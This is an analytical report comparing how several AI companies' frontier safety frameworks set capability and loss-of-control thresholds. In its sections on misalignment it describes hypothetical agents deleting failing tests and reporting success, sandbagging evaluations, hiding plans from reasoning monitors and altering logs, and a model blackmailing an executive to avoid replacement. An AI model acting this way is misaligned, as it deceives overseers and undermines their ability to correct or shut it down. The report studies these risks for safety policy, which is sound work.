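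For cyberattacks, Nova 2.0 Lite solved four of the 40 Cybench exercises alone and six with guidance, mostly easy ones. Testers then connected it to Hack The Box, a platform with realistic practice networks. They let it work alone, then gave it extra context where it had failed, and finally had people work alongside it. They saw only a marginal improvement in cloud security testing, within 10 percent of the human baseline, and concluded that the model would not enable a moderately skilled attacker to find and exploit new, high-value flaws.

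METR also judged the model to be below the threshold for automated AI research, relying mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied. In one RE-Bench task, the model designed and compared a series of language models but overlooked the need to train one. Amazon also gave METR information that put an upper limit on how long the company could have been using the model internally before release. METR evidently considered this relevant to the risk, although Amazon's framework attaches no consequence to internal use.

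### How scores became verdicts

Neither evaluation has a score at which a model would reach a threshold. Amazon sent test results on weapons and on AI research to outside assessors and relied on its own staff for cyberattacks. In each case, people judged whether the evidence matched the written definition.

This works well when a model fails at something much easier than the threshold requires. A model that solves one security exercise in 40 is very unlikely to help anyone find valuable new flaws, and a model that cannot finish a single engineering task cannot replace a research department. The cyber and AI research verdicts rest largely on such failures.

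Amazon's verdict on weapons is harder to support from the benchmarks. Nova 2.0 Lite outscored expert virologists on the VCT, so the test cannot show that the model lacks an expert's knowledge. Amazon therefore had to argue that knowledge is not enough to make a weapon. That is true, but it does not establish how much more a novice would need. The study with nearly 800 people is better evidence on that point than any of the benchmarks, but it has the fewest published details.

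A failure is also poor evidence of low capability if safeguards caused it. In one exercise, a content filter stopped Nova Premier before it could write the final exploit. Krishna and colleagues attribute some unfinished cryptography exercises to the model's safety training "rather than a gap in technical knowledge". If they are right, those results do not show the model's maximum capability, which the first round of tests is supposed to measure. METR noticed that filters were also on during the multi-agent simulations and recommended repeating some of the tests without them. For Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon gave METR information to help rule out severe underestimation of the model's research ability.

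### Ergo and the unrevised threshold

Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least once a year. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published that November, and the Nova 2.0 Lite evaluation both still link to the February text. It is unclear whether Amazon has revised the framework since.

The thresholds matter more for Amazon's latest model, Ergo, which Amazon (2026) introduced on 1 December with downloadable weights. Ergo scored 74.2 percent on the software-engineering benchmark DeepSWE, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 69.2 percent. Ergo is probably much closer to the cyber threshold than a model that solved four of 40 exercises, although writing software and attacking it are different skills.

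Ergo's licence forbids users from bypassing its safeguards, but KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reported a day after the release that altered versions without the safeguards were already circulating. So under its own rules, Amazon could hardly have released Ergo this way without first judging the model to be below all three thresholds.

Amazon might have reached that judgement by comparing Ergo with rival models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, another model anyone can download, scored 77.9 percent on DeepSWE. Amazon counts only uplift beyond other public tools, so it could argue that Ergo adds little to what attackers already have. The framework gives internet search as an example of such a tool but does not specify whether rival models count.

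### One line or several

The argument for Amazon's design is that a company has only one decision to make for each danger. Each extra level adds a boundary whose wording, such as "material" or "meaningful", is open to dispute, and extra levels achieve little if they do not change what the company does. Microsoft, for example, requires the same reduction in risk before releasing a model rated High as one rated Critical. Amazon's weapons threshold is also fairly standard. The Frontier Model Forum found that most frameworks contain a version of the same biological threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon.

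But a single threshold is unclear if its wording is subjective. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because thresholds so often depend on subjective terms. When there is only one threshold, a disagreement over the word "reliably" can determine whether a model gets a full set of extra safeguards or none.

The stronger argument for steps below the critical threshold is that safeguards take time to build. Amazon describes its current security as a baseline for the more advanced protections it is still developing for models at the thresholds. The framework does not require these protections to be ready when a model gets close to a threshold. A lower level could require Amazon to finish them before a model reaches the threshold, so that a sudden improvement between two models would not leave it with a dangerous model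 and unfinished defences. The Seoul commitments also include checking whether a model is approaching a threshold, but Amazon does not define "approaching".

Amazon has in effect already used an intermediate step. It added safeguards that its framework did not require after Nemesys found radiological uplift in a model below the threshold. When Nemesys found that Nova Premier had one of the capabilities needed for a biological weapon, Amazon's published response was to promise more rigorous tests for future models. Both responses may have been sensible, but Amazon chose them case by case. A single warning level below each threshold, with a fixed response, would have settled in advance what either finding required and kept most of the current design's simplicity.

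## Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia: ratings that depend on how a model is used

Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, the three companies for which METR recorded no capability thresholds, consider how people will use a model as well as what it can do. The same model can therefore be low-risk in one product and high-risk in another. Amazon's thresholds, by contrast, describe only what a model can do. The Seoul commitments allow a company to consider the setting in which a model runs, but still require it to state what risk it would find intolerable.

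### Cohere's chart of harms

Cohere sells language models to businesses, which use them for work such as customer support and analysing contracts. Its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* covers deliberate misuse and the harm a model can do in ordinary use. For each possible harm, Cohere estimates the likelihood and severity in the business where the model will run. It gives four examples, which it calls illustrative.

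| Harm | Setting | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Managers use résumé summaries when hiring | High | High |
| Insecure code | Developers write software that handles company data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | A user asks a writing assistant for such stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | A user asks for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

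Cohere rates the likelihood of discrimination as high because a large body of research documents it. It also rates the severity as high because a biased summary can, without anyone intending it, keep an applicant from getting a job and, at scale, harm whole groups of people. Malware can cause widespread financial loss and identity theft, but Cohere rates its likelihood as low because employers typically control what staff may do with company tools.

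Cohere has no formula for combining its likelihood and severity ratings, and it doesn't tie any rating to a particular action. If the two were multiplied, as is usual, discrimination could easily rank above malware, which is a reasonable priority for a company that supplies personnel departments. But Cohere doesn't define "low" likelihood numerically. If one user in 100,000 tried to make malware, a service with two million users would have 20 people trying.

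### Cohere's one bright line

Cohere's framework has one test for launching a model, which it calls its "bright line". A model is acceptable if evaluations show no significant regressions from versions already launched. Staff must investigate and mitigate any regression before release. The chief scientist then judges whether the model is ready, under authority delegated by the chief executive. The framework has no capability threshold, no level of intolerable risk and no condition for stopping development.

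This test could delay a launch, but it compares a model with its predecessor instead of with a limit on harm. Suppose the current model complies with 5 of every 100 requests for malware, and one in ten of the resulting programs works. A new model also complies with 5, but eight in ten of its programs work. The refusal rate is unchanged and a coding benchmark would show an improvement, but the new model produces 4 working pieces of malware per 100 requests instead of 0.5.

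Small declines can also add up. If Cohere treated a drop of one percentage point as insignificant, ten successive versions could together lose ten points without any of them failing the test.

Cohere acknowledges that other companies use capability thresholds, but does not use them itself because it considers research on the likelihood of catastrophic harm immature. It gives the example of biological risk, where studies had not covered all the steps between getting information and causing harm, or systematically compared language models with the internet. When it announced the framework, Cohere (2025) wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks".

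The criticism of the research was fair in part, but the evidence has since grown. METR cites OpenAI's finding that its deep research model, before safeguards, was close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Nemesys later ran a large study of weapons uplift for Amazon. In any case, a company can set a threshold without knowing that the danger is likely. It can promise to withhold a model if a controlled study finds that novices using it get much further towards a weapon than novices with only the internet.

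### When the model leaves the business

Cohere's main argument is that risk depends on who uses a model and where. A tool that only a bank's employees can use is less exposed to criminals than a public chatbot, and Cohere acknowledges that the same model would pose different risks in a consumer product. Context also affects which answers are appropriate, so Cohere offers a "contextual" safety setting for customers such as teachers and journalists who need to discuss violent events, and a "strict" one for employers who want tighter limits.

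But a model keeps its capabilities when the setting changes. Cohere (2026) writes that in most cases customers run its models on their own computers, where Cohere cannot see what they ask. A bank has good reasons to keep its documents from a supplier, but Cohere then cannot check whether the employer's controls work. It can revoke an abusive account only where it can see the abuse, and otherwise relies on customers to monitor use.

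Once a model's weights are published, its use is no longer confined to business settings. On 20 May 2026, Cohere (2026) released Command A+ under the Apache 2.0 licence, advertising "complete control over deployment" and no licensing restrictions. Anyone can download the model and run it on as few as two Nvidia H100 chips. Cohere's usage policy applies to customers who use the model under a commercial agreement, while the open version is covered by the Apache licence.

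Cohere's chart lists malware as unlikely on the condition that an employer supervises the user, but a stranger who downloads Command A+ may have no such employer. Under Cohere's own method, an open release is a new context that needs a new rating, and the model's documentation page does not give one. The danger may still be small if Command A+ is not very good at writing malware. Cohere would have to measure that capability to find out, as the other companies' thresholds require.

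Cohere does not appear to have published a later version of its framework.

### NAVER's scale and matrix

NAVER, the South Korean internet company behind the HyperCLOVA X models, published its framework on 17 June 2024, less than a month after the Seoul summit. The company uses a scale to decide when to evaluate models for loss of control, and a matrix to decide what to do about misuse (NAVER, 2024).

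The scale divides AI into "hyperscale", "frontier" and "future" systems. Hyperscale systems have no evaluation cycle. Frontier systems are the most capable that exist now or will arrive in the next few years, and NAVER aims to evaluate them every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. Future systems will get an evaluation cycle when their capabilities are clearer.

NAVER does not specify how to measure a sixfold increase. On a test scored out of 100, a model that already scores 17 cannot improve that much. NAVER suggests computing power as an indicator, which works better because training compute has no such ceiling. According to METR, Anthropic used a similar trigger of a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. NAVER's time limit was therefore stricter than Anthropic's, but its growth trigger was looser. NAVER's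 scale determines only when to evaluate a model, not what result would be unacceptable.

The matrix comes closer to a limit. It combines a system's purpose with its need for safety guardrails.

| Purpose | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General | Deploy and monitor | Withhold until additional safety measures are in place |
| Special | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

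In its press release, NAVER gave developing biochemical materials as an example of a special purpose. Suppose NAVER builds a model that designs new compounds for pharmaceutical companies. If tests show little danger, NAVER can offer it to authorised chemists. If the model also readily designs nerve agents, it has a high need for guardrails and NAVER must not deploy it.

Suppose a public chatbot has the same knowledge of nerve agents. Because its purpose is general, NAVER would withhold it only until its safeguards were good enough. The matrix therefore bans a tool for a few vetted chemists but only delays a chatbot that anyone can use. NAVER may have intended the ban for systems whose purpose is itself dangerous, because the framework lists "biochemical weaponization" as a special use. But a ban limited to such systems would rarely matter, since no reputable company would want to sell one.

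The matrix also does not define when the need for guardrails is high. NAVER's teams estimate the probability of each risk over a system's lifetime, but the framework does not specify what probability or amount of harm would move a system from one column to the other. "Do not deploy" is still the clearest prohibition in any of the three companies' frameworks, although NAVER softened it by writing that such cases might arise "in theory".

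### NAVER's move from models to services

NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July, removes the prohibition, the three-month cycle, the sixfold trigger and the loss-of-control category. NAVER now rates the services it builds with AI instead of the underlying models.

NAVER places a service in a "special domain" if it uses high-impact AI, as defined by South Korea's AI law, which has been in force since January 2026. All other services belong to the general domain, which NAVER divides into broad and narrow uses. NAVER then considers the possible impact on people's lives and safety, their economic interests, and fair treatment.

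| Level of service risk | Services | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| High | Special domain, high impact | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating safety afterwards |
| Notable | Special domain with low impact, or general domain with broad use and high impact | Put suitable safety measures in place before launch |
| Low | General domain, narrow use and low impact | Put suitable safety measures in place, then respond to problems after launch |

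NAVER has good reason to look at whole services, because one product may now combine several models, some from other companies, and the combination can create problems that no single model has. The same model may also need different precautions in a shopping agent than in a medical service. Edaily reported that NAVER had already used the new review process on its AI Tab service, from design to launch.

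But the top level now requires an assessment rather than a refusal to launch. NAVER promises to decide whether each service meets its safety standards, and gives the board the final say, but the framework does not set out those standards. Under the new matrix, the risk from the chatbot that knows about nerve agents can be no higher than "notable", however dangerous its answers are, because a general chatbot is outside the special domain. The 2024 framework would at least have required NAVER to withhold it until additional safeguards were ready.

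### Nvidia's first score

Nvidia makes AI models for uses ranging from robotics to drug discovery, as well as the chips that run them. The current edition of its framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), applies from August 2025. It begins with a quick assessment that gives each model a model risk (MR) score from 1 to 5. Nvidia scores the model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy separately, and the highest of the three becomes the overall score.

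| Score | Examples of use | Examples of capabilities | Autonomy | What Nvidia requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment | Object detection, translation | Responds to requests | Engineers document test results |
| MR2 | Finance, education | Text generation, visual reasoning | Deterministic agent | Engineers document test results |
| MR3 | Healthcare, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers document mitigations and test results, and review them periodically |
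| MR4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | A detailed risk assessment and a business unit leader's approval |
| MR5 | – | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that acts without user approval | A detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee |

Suppose a shop uses a model to answer customers' questions. Retail scores 1, text generation scores 2 and responding to requests scores 1, so the model is rated MR2, after its highest score. If the shop lets the same model order stock without anyone's approval, its autonomy scores 5 and the model becomes MR5. An independent committee must then approve it, though Nvidia gives its own AI ethics committee as an example.

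Taking the highest score is cautious, because a harmless use cannot offset a dangerous capability. Ordinary safeguards do not lower the score either. For example, the software a self-driving car uses to recognise its surroundings stays at MR3 even if it works perfectly. But Nvidia can reduce an MR5 model to MR4 by testing it for a defined use and technically restricting it to that use.

### Nvidia's second score

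For MR4 and MR5 models, the detailed assessment scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency gets a score from 1 to 4. Each other factor gets 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher scores for harm that lasts longer, arrives faster, or is harder to detect or predict.

Simkin and colleagues give a template in which disinformation starts at 49 and falls to 5 after Nvidia blocks harmful prompts, limits the rate of requests and adds a hidden watermark. The formula cannot actually produce 49, and the nearest possible score is 48. One set of ratings that nearly fits the example is:

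Before: 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 48

After: 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 5

Here the prompt filter reduces the frequency from high to very low, the rate limit makes the harm gradual instead of instantaneous, and the watermark makes it easier to detect. A downloaded copy without the filter or the rate limit would score 4 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 1) = 32, even if the watermark survived. Simkin and colleagues concede that Nvidia has fewer ways to reduce risk when people can download a model.

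A more basic problem is that Nvidia's formula does not count victims. "Severity" covers only how long a harm lasts and how quickly it begins, so the formula can score frequent insults well above a rare epidemic. A model that very rarely helps someone start an epidemic, whose effects are permanent, rapid, hard to detect and random, scores 1 × (2 + 1) × (1 + 2) = 9. A chatbot that often insults people, causing brief, instantaneous, obvious and random harm, scores 4 × (0.5 + 2) × (0.5 + 2) = 25.

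Nvidia puts little weight on the exact number and uses the scores mainly to compare models and risks. That may help engineers choose between safeguards, but the framework sets no maximum score for release. It links the MR score to "the maximum permissible harm" without defining that maximum, and mentions pausing development "when necessary" without specifying when.

### An open model without a published score

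Nvidia also wrote that it was not developing any frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. The Seoul definition includes models that only match those capabilities.

In June 2026, Nvidia (2026) publicly released the weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which it describes as a "frontier-scale" general-purpose model. The model may not meet Nvidia's definition of a frontier model, since "frontier-scale" does not mean that it outperforms every other model. But a general-purpose model probably has the "undefined capabilities" that score MR5. Nvidia cannot lower the rating to MR4 by technically restricting the model's use, because anyone who has the weights can decide how to use it.

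Nvidia promises in its framework to store all relevant data from the risk evaluation in model cards, but neither the overview nor the safety section of Nemotron's card gives an MR score or a hazard score. The card warns that the model is especially susceptible to jailbreaks and prompt injection, and that an agent built on it without effective security controls could let an attacker run code remotely. Nvidia advises developers to add their own guardrails, which leaves much of the model's safety to people it does not supervise.

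### What a threshold based on use would need

A company could meet the Seoul promise with a threshold that depends on how a model is used. Cohere, for example, could promise never to publish the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and to offer that model only to vetted customers whose use it can monitor. An outsider who found the weights online could tell that Cohere had broken this rule.

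Such a rule needs a capability test as well as a description of the customer, so that the company knows which models it applies to. It also has to cover the least controlled setting that a release makes possible. For a model on Cohere's own servers, that might mean use by a customer's careless employee, while Command A+ and Nemotron 3 Ultra can be used by anyone with the right hardware.

None of the three companies has a rule like this, although NAVER's former "do not deploy" category came closest.

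The European Union's code of practice is more specific than the Seoul text. As METR quotes it, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, though they may add other measures. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Cohere's chart and NAVER's new matrix would not satisfy this, because neither measures capability. Nvidia's MR scale includes capabilities, but its top score already applies to models with many undefined capabilities. If Nemotron 3 Ultra is MR5, the scale has no higher tier for a more dangerous model.

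## Which frameworks cover misalignment and loss of control

Most thresholds in the eight frameworks concern people who use a model to do harm. Loss of control can happen without such a person, and the Seoul commitments did not require companies to plan for it. By the Paris summit, only NAVER and xAI had named it as a danger, and only xAI had proposed tests for it.

### Coverage in February 2025

The table sorts the versions current at the summit, except that Nvidia's row describes the edition of August 2025.

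| Coverage | Company | What the company tracked | What had to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Meta | Cyber, chemical and biological dangers only | – |
| None | Cohere | Misuse and harmful outputs in business settings | – |
| None, but a possible addition | G42 | Biological and cyber threats, with autonomous operation as a candidate for later | – |
| A capability that could lead there | Microsoft | Autonomy, up to fully automated AI research | Bring a High or Critical rating down before release |
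| A capability that could lead there | Amazon | Fully automated AI research | No release without adequate safeguards |
| A capability that could lead there | Nvidia | How autonomously a model operates | Detailed assessment and approval at the top scores |
| Loss of control named | NAVER | Severe disempowerment of humanity | Evaluation every three months, with no set response to the result |
| Loss of control named | xAI | Lying, and what the model values | Safeguards count as adequate only if scores stay within limits, which were still examples |

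The older frameworks covered little more. METR's December 2025 survey lists automated AI research or self-improvement for Anthropic and OpenAI, but not misalignment. Google DeepMind is the only company in the survey with a domain called "misalignment". Magic, a Californian start-up, tracks whether a model could copy itself and keep itself running.

NAVER defined loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". This is a very high threshold, and an agent that locked a bank's staff out of their computers would not meet it. The company planned to check whether this risk grew as its models advanced, but it did not name a test or a result that would concern it.

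Nvidia's framework, by Simkin and colleagues, lists four frontier hazards: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Loss of control is not on the list, but some of the safeguards the framework suggests would help people keep control of a model. These are stopping models from setting their own sub-goals, restricting long tasks and web browsing, and keeping a person involved in every high-stakes decision. Engineering teams choose which safeguards to use, so none of these is compulsory, even for a highly autonomous model.

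Even the companies whose frameworks don't cover misalignment or loss of control mention parts of the problem. Cohere lists "excessive agency" among the risks of deployment, a term that usually means giving a model more power to act than its task requires. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) mentions that deception could make test results unreliable and that automated AI research could make a model more capable, but it treats neither as a danger in its own right. Its threat scenarios all describe what a "threat actor" might do with a model, so they don't include a model that causes harm unprompted.

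### Why a capability threshold misses what a model tends to do

Capability tests measure what a model can do when testers give it a task and help it complete the task, so they do not show how the model tends to behave.

Suppose a company trains two versions of a coding agent, and both can do three days' work alone. When its program fails a test, the first agent reports the failure, while the second deletes the test and reports success. Microsoft would rate both High on autonomy, and Amazon would put both below its threshold for automated AI research, even though the difference would matter a great deal to anyone who left the agents to work unsupervised.

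Propensities are also harder to measure, because a harmful one may rarely show itself. Suppose an agent sabotages one task in 100,000. If testers run 1,000 tasks, the chance that they see no sabotage at all is

0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

If a model sabotaged one task in 100,000, a company running a million tasks a day would have about ten cases of sabotage daily. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below that level, testers would need about 300,000 runs without any sabotage. By contrast, one clear success is often enough to show that a model has a capability.

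Capability thresholds are still useful for weak models. If a model cannot finish a single research task, as Amazon found with Nova Premier, the company does not need to know whether it would sabotage a research department. Once a model can do the research, the company needs evidence about either the model's tendencies or the controls around it. Under the European Union's code of practice, as METR quotes it, companies "may additionally" consider tendencies when they define their risk tiers, but they are not required to.

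### xAI's tests of honesty and values

xAI's February 2025 draft was the only one of the eight frameworks with thresholds for propensities. xAI named four properties that might make a model harder to control: deception, power-seeking, "fitness maximization", which means spreading AIs similar to itself, and incorrigibility, which means resisting changes to its values. It gave five example limits and later dropped them all.

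| What xAI would test | Example limit, February 2025 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying on the MASK benchmark | Below 50% | Below 1 in 2 | No published limit |
| Correlation between what the model values and coercive power | Below 0 | Dropped | – |
| Correlation with non-coercive power | Below 0.5 | Dropped | – |
| Correlation with fitness | Below 0.5 | Dropped | – |
| Corrigibility score | Above 0.2 | Dropped | – |
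| Sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement | – | Tested, without a limit | No published limit |

MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, and it separates lying from being wrong. Testers ask a question neutrally and treat the answer as what the model believes. They then ask again in a situation that pressures the model to say something else. For example, a model might first say that a toy contains lead. Testers then give it the role of the manufacturer's press assistant, with orders to protect sales, and a parent asks about the toy. If the model now says the toy is lead-free, it has lied. If it had also said this in answer to the neutral question, it would only have been mistaken.

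A limit of 50 percent is lenient. A model that lied to 49 of every 100 such parents would pass.

The link to loss of control is also indirect. The press assistant lied because its employer wanted it to, so it was still under its employer's control. xAI's concern still makes sense, since people cannot supervise a model if they cannot trust its account of its own work. A more direct evaluation would check whether the model lies about its work without being told to, for instance about a deleted test.

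The other four limits concern what xAI called a model's utility function, meaning its preferences over outcomes. Researchers can estimate this by asking the model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitting a number to each outcome that best explains the choices. They then measure how these numbers correlate with, for example, the power each outcome would give the AI. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise exactly in step, 0 means no such link, and −1 means that one falls in step as the other rises. Under xAI's examples, the correlation for Grok would have had to be negative for coercive power but could have been moderately positive for other kinds.

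A correlation describes the general pattern, which may hide the one preference that matters. Suppose testers rank ten outcomes by how much coercive power they would give an AI. A model prefers less power to more across the first nine, but it likes the tenth and most coercive outcome best of all. The rank correlation is

1 − (6 × 240) / (10 × 99) ≈ −0.45

The model would comfortably pass a limit of 0, even though the outcome it ranks highest is the worst of the ten. Its answers to hypothetical questions may also differ from how it would act as an agent with real tools.

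xAI did not explain the scale of its corrigibility score. For misuse, it had printed a reference score beside each example, but it gave none here, so readers could not tell whether 0.2 was demanding. One feature of the draft was stricter than Amazon's framework. xAI intended to have adequate safeguards in place before broad internal use as well as before release, which matters because an uncontrolled model could do damage inside the company that built it.

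### The limit that survived, and Grok's scores

In August 2025, xAI made the MASK limit a condition for deployment and dropped the four limits on values without explaining why. It added a test for sycophancy but set no limit for it. It also weakened its emergency plan. In February, xAI had written that it "would" temporarily shut down a system if letting it run would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe, but in August it changed "would" to "may".

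Grok narrowly met the remaining limit. According to xAI's model cards, Grok 4 lied on 43 percent of MASK questions, and Grok 4.1 lied on 49 percent when it reasoned before answering and 46 percent when it did not. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 50 percent is about 1.6 points, so a model that scored 49 percent could easily fail on another set of similar questions.

Sycophancy rose more sharply, from 7 percent for Grok 4 to between 19 and 23 percent for Grok 4.1. This had no consequence under the framework because xAI had set no limit on sycophancy.

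xAI also wrote that its models did not show high levels of concerning propensities in real-world settings. It pointed to Grok's presence on the social network X, where the public can see and criticise its answers. This should expose flattery and obvious falsehoods. It is less likely to expose a good lie, which readers would not recognise as one, or misbehaviour by an agent working on a customer's private files.

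### How a deceptive model could pass

A model that hides its aims would have good reason to behave well in a test. xAI acknowledged part of this problem, writing that a model might change its behaviour, intentionally or not, if it recognised that it was being tested.

Suppose one model in ten has harmful aims that it hides, and that models without such aims pass a test 95 percent of the time. If only 30 percent of the deceptive models pass, a pass lowers the chance that a model has hidden aims from 10 percent to 3.4 percent. But if the deceptive models usually recognise the test and 90 percent of them pass, the chance falls only to 9.5 percent. More capable models are more likely to recognise a test, so a pass is weaker evidence that they have no hidden aims.

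Another weakness of MASK is that it detects a lie by comparing two answers, so a model that gave the same false answer both times would look mistaken rather than dishonest. Testers might notice that it was wrong about something it should know, but the lying score would not count the answer as a lie.

The tests are still useful, because many models lie or cut corners without hiding it, and a company that measures this can train against it. But a good score is much better evidence that a model lacks these ordinary faults than that it has no hidden aims.

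### Google DeepMind assumed the worst instead

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, published on 4 February 2025, covers "deceptive alignment", which it defines as the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. It assesses whether a model would be able to do this, without relying on the model's tendencies or estimating how likely it is.

The answer depends on the model's situational awareness (whether it can work out and use relevant facts about where and how it is running) and its stealth (whether it can get around basic oversight).

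| Level | The model has enough of both abilities that | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | Without further safeguards, Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control | An automated monitor checks the model's written reasoning in high-stakes uses |
| Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 | Google DeepMind cannot rule this out even with monitoring | Research continues |

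Suppose an agent manages a company's servers. At level 1, it might be able to work out which logs its supervisors read and change a backup without leaving a trace in them. But it would have to plan this in its written reasoning, where the monitor could catch it. At level 2, it could make the same plan without the monitor noticing.

Google DeepMind wants developers to support deployment with a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough. At first, the developer can argue that the model is too weak to undermine human control. Once that is no longer true, the developer has to show that its monitoring would catch a malicious model, using red-team exercises called control evaluations. Both arguments have to hold "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control", so the developer cannot rely on the model appearing well-intentioned.

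A model that recognised a capability test could still appear too weak to be dangerous by failing it on purpose, though testers can make this harder by fine-tuning the model to do well on the task. Level 1 monitoring also depends on the model's written reasoning being readable and complete, so it would fail if a model learned to leave out its real plans.

The main gap is at level 2, where Google DeepMind offered no safeguard. Its general rules say only that a response plan "may involve" pausing deployment or further development when available mitigations are not enough. Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against loss of control "remain vastly underdeveloped" across the industry, and that companies typically describe open research questions instead.

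### Why other companies left it out

Meta, Microsoft and Cohere each gave reasons that explain the omission, although none of them was writing specifically about misalignment.

Meta relied on its rule that testers must be able to simulate a path to each catastrophe, and on its wish to put urgent dangers before theoretical ones. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it treats a danger that has no test as if it did not exist. It was also possible to design a test, since Google DeepMind's levels, published one day after Meta's framework, concern abilities that testers can measure without simulating a catastrophe.

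Microsoft's framework omits deceptive behavior, and its focus on capabilities explains this better than its time horizon does. Because the framework tracks only what models can do, it has no place for a test of how they tend to behave. It is limited to capabilities that could emerge in the "short-to-medium term" and leaves more speculative ones to continuing research, but its Critical level for autonomy is the full automation of AI research. A model that deceives its supervisors about one task seems no more remote than that.

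Cohere concentrated on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today" and treated autonomy and self-replication as speculative. Cohere was right that the research was immature. In 2026, Meta still described its loss-of-control threat models as nascent, and xAI called exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". A company whose models summarise contracts may also reasonably worry more about insecure code than about a rogue AI.

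However, Cohere's own standard would have allowed it to cover some misalignment. An agent that deletes a failing test is observable, and xAI had proposed a way to measure lying one day before Cohere published its framework. Cohere could have tracked such failures in business software without assuming that an AI will escape from its developers. A false report from an agent might cost a customer money long before it threatened anyone's life.

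### Meta's loss-of-control domain

In April 2026, Meta added loss of control to its framework. Meta defined loss of control as people losing the ability to steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could significantly affect the real world, with no feasible way to regain it.

Meta kept the rule that testers must be able to simulate a scenario, but it now bases scenarios on the failure of controls rather than on how a catastrophe might unfold. It identified controls that would have to fail in many different kinds of catastrophe, and defined its catastrophic outcomes as the failures of two of them.

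The first failure is losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment. This could happen if AI development moved faster than the company's testing, or if a model behaved differently in tests than in use. The second is losing the ability to monitor a model in operation, because the model either disables its monitors or learns to avoid them. Meta assumes that if such a failure lasted, catastrophic harm would eventually follow. It also considers loss of control about as likely in internal use as after release.

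Testing has two stages. Meta first checks for basic abilities, using three examples:

- completing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more
- changing its performance on chosen tests when testers set it up to do so
- carrying out a second, conflicting task alongside the one it was given, without doing the main task much worse

A model with none of these is rated moderate or lower and needs no specific safeguards. A model with any of them goes on to harder tests of whether it can do a senior research engineer's work, or can recognise tests and monitors and get around them undetected. If Meta cannot rule out that a model can evade detection, it treats the model as able to do so. This is stricter than usual capability testing, in which a model that fails a test stays in the lower tier.

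Meta also says these tests are not enough, because a model's ability to contribute to a scenario does not by itself indicate whether it is likely to do so. It therefore gives example propensity limits for models that reach the two-hour checkpoint or can hide a malicious task behind a normal one. These are at least 40 percent on MASK and at most 50 percent on the Agent Misalignment test.

Meta sets a minimum score for MASK, so the score must measure honesty rather than lying. If every response that is not a lie counts as honest, a model could lie 60 percent of the time and pass, which would make Meta's limit looser than the one xAI used in 2025. Meta does not describe the other test, but the name recalls experiments that Anthropic published in 2025. In those, a model managing a fictional company's e-mail learned that the company planned to replace it, and could blackmail an executive to prevent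 this. If Meta's test is similar, a model could misbehave in half of the scenarios and still meet the limit. Meta calls both numbers illustrative and subject to revision.

Some of the best-known dangers have no tier. Meta's list of emerging risks that need more research includes a model that copies its own weights out of the company, or acquires money and computing power for itself. It also includes gradual loss of human oversight, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer check or overrule it. Although these risks have no threshold, listing them commits Meta to investigating them, a commitment it did not make in 2025.

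The reporting rules may be as useful as the limits. Meta promises that its preparedness reports will cover undesirable behaviour that training has encouraged, such as scheming or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The reports should also describe changes in training that make a model's reasoning harder to interpret. Such changes could weaken the kind of monitoring that Google DeepMind relies on. For internal use, Meta plans a separate risk report and will give the authorities summaries "as appropriate".

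As of October 2026, Meta had not rated any of its Muse models High for loss of control.

### The other companies by late 2026

xAI moved in the opposite direction from Meta. Its June 2026 framework has a clearer definition of loss of control than the earlier versions, covering people's ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. xAI also describes more kinds of testing, including simulated deployments and red-teaming of agents in closed environments. But it names no benchmark and publishes no limit for any of them. In sixteen months, xAI went from five example limits to one real limit and then to none. It may still use MASK internally, but an outsider could no longer tell what score would stop a release.

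NAVER dropped loss of control from its framework when it began rating services instead of models. Microsoft added it to its own in February 2026 but did not define any levels for it.

According to the technology magazine THE Journal, the draft code of conduct that Microsoft published in September 2026 puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

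The code of conduct covers shutdown, which Microsoft's autonomy scale does not. But the code sets a goal for training and, unlike a threshold, does not determine what the company does if training fails. If Microsoft found that a new agent ignored one shutdown command in 200, the agent would violate the code, but the framework has no loss-of-control level for deciding whether to withhold the agent.

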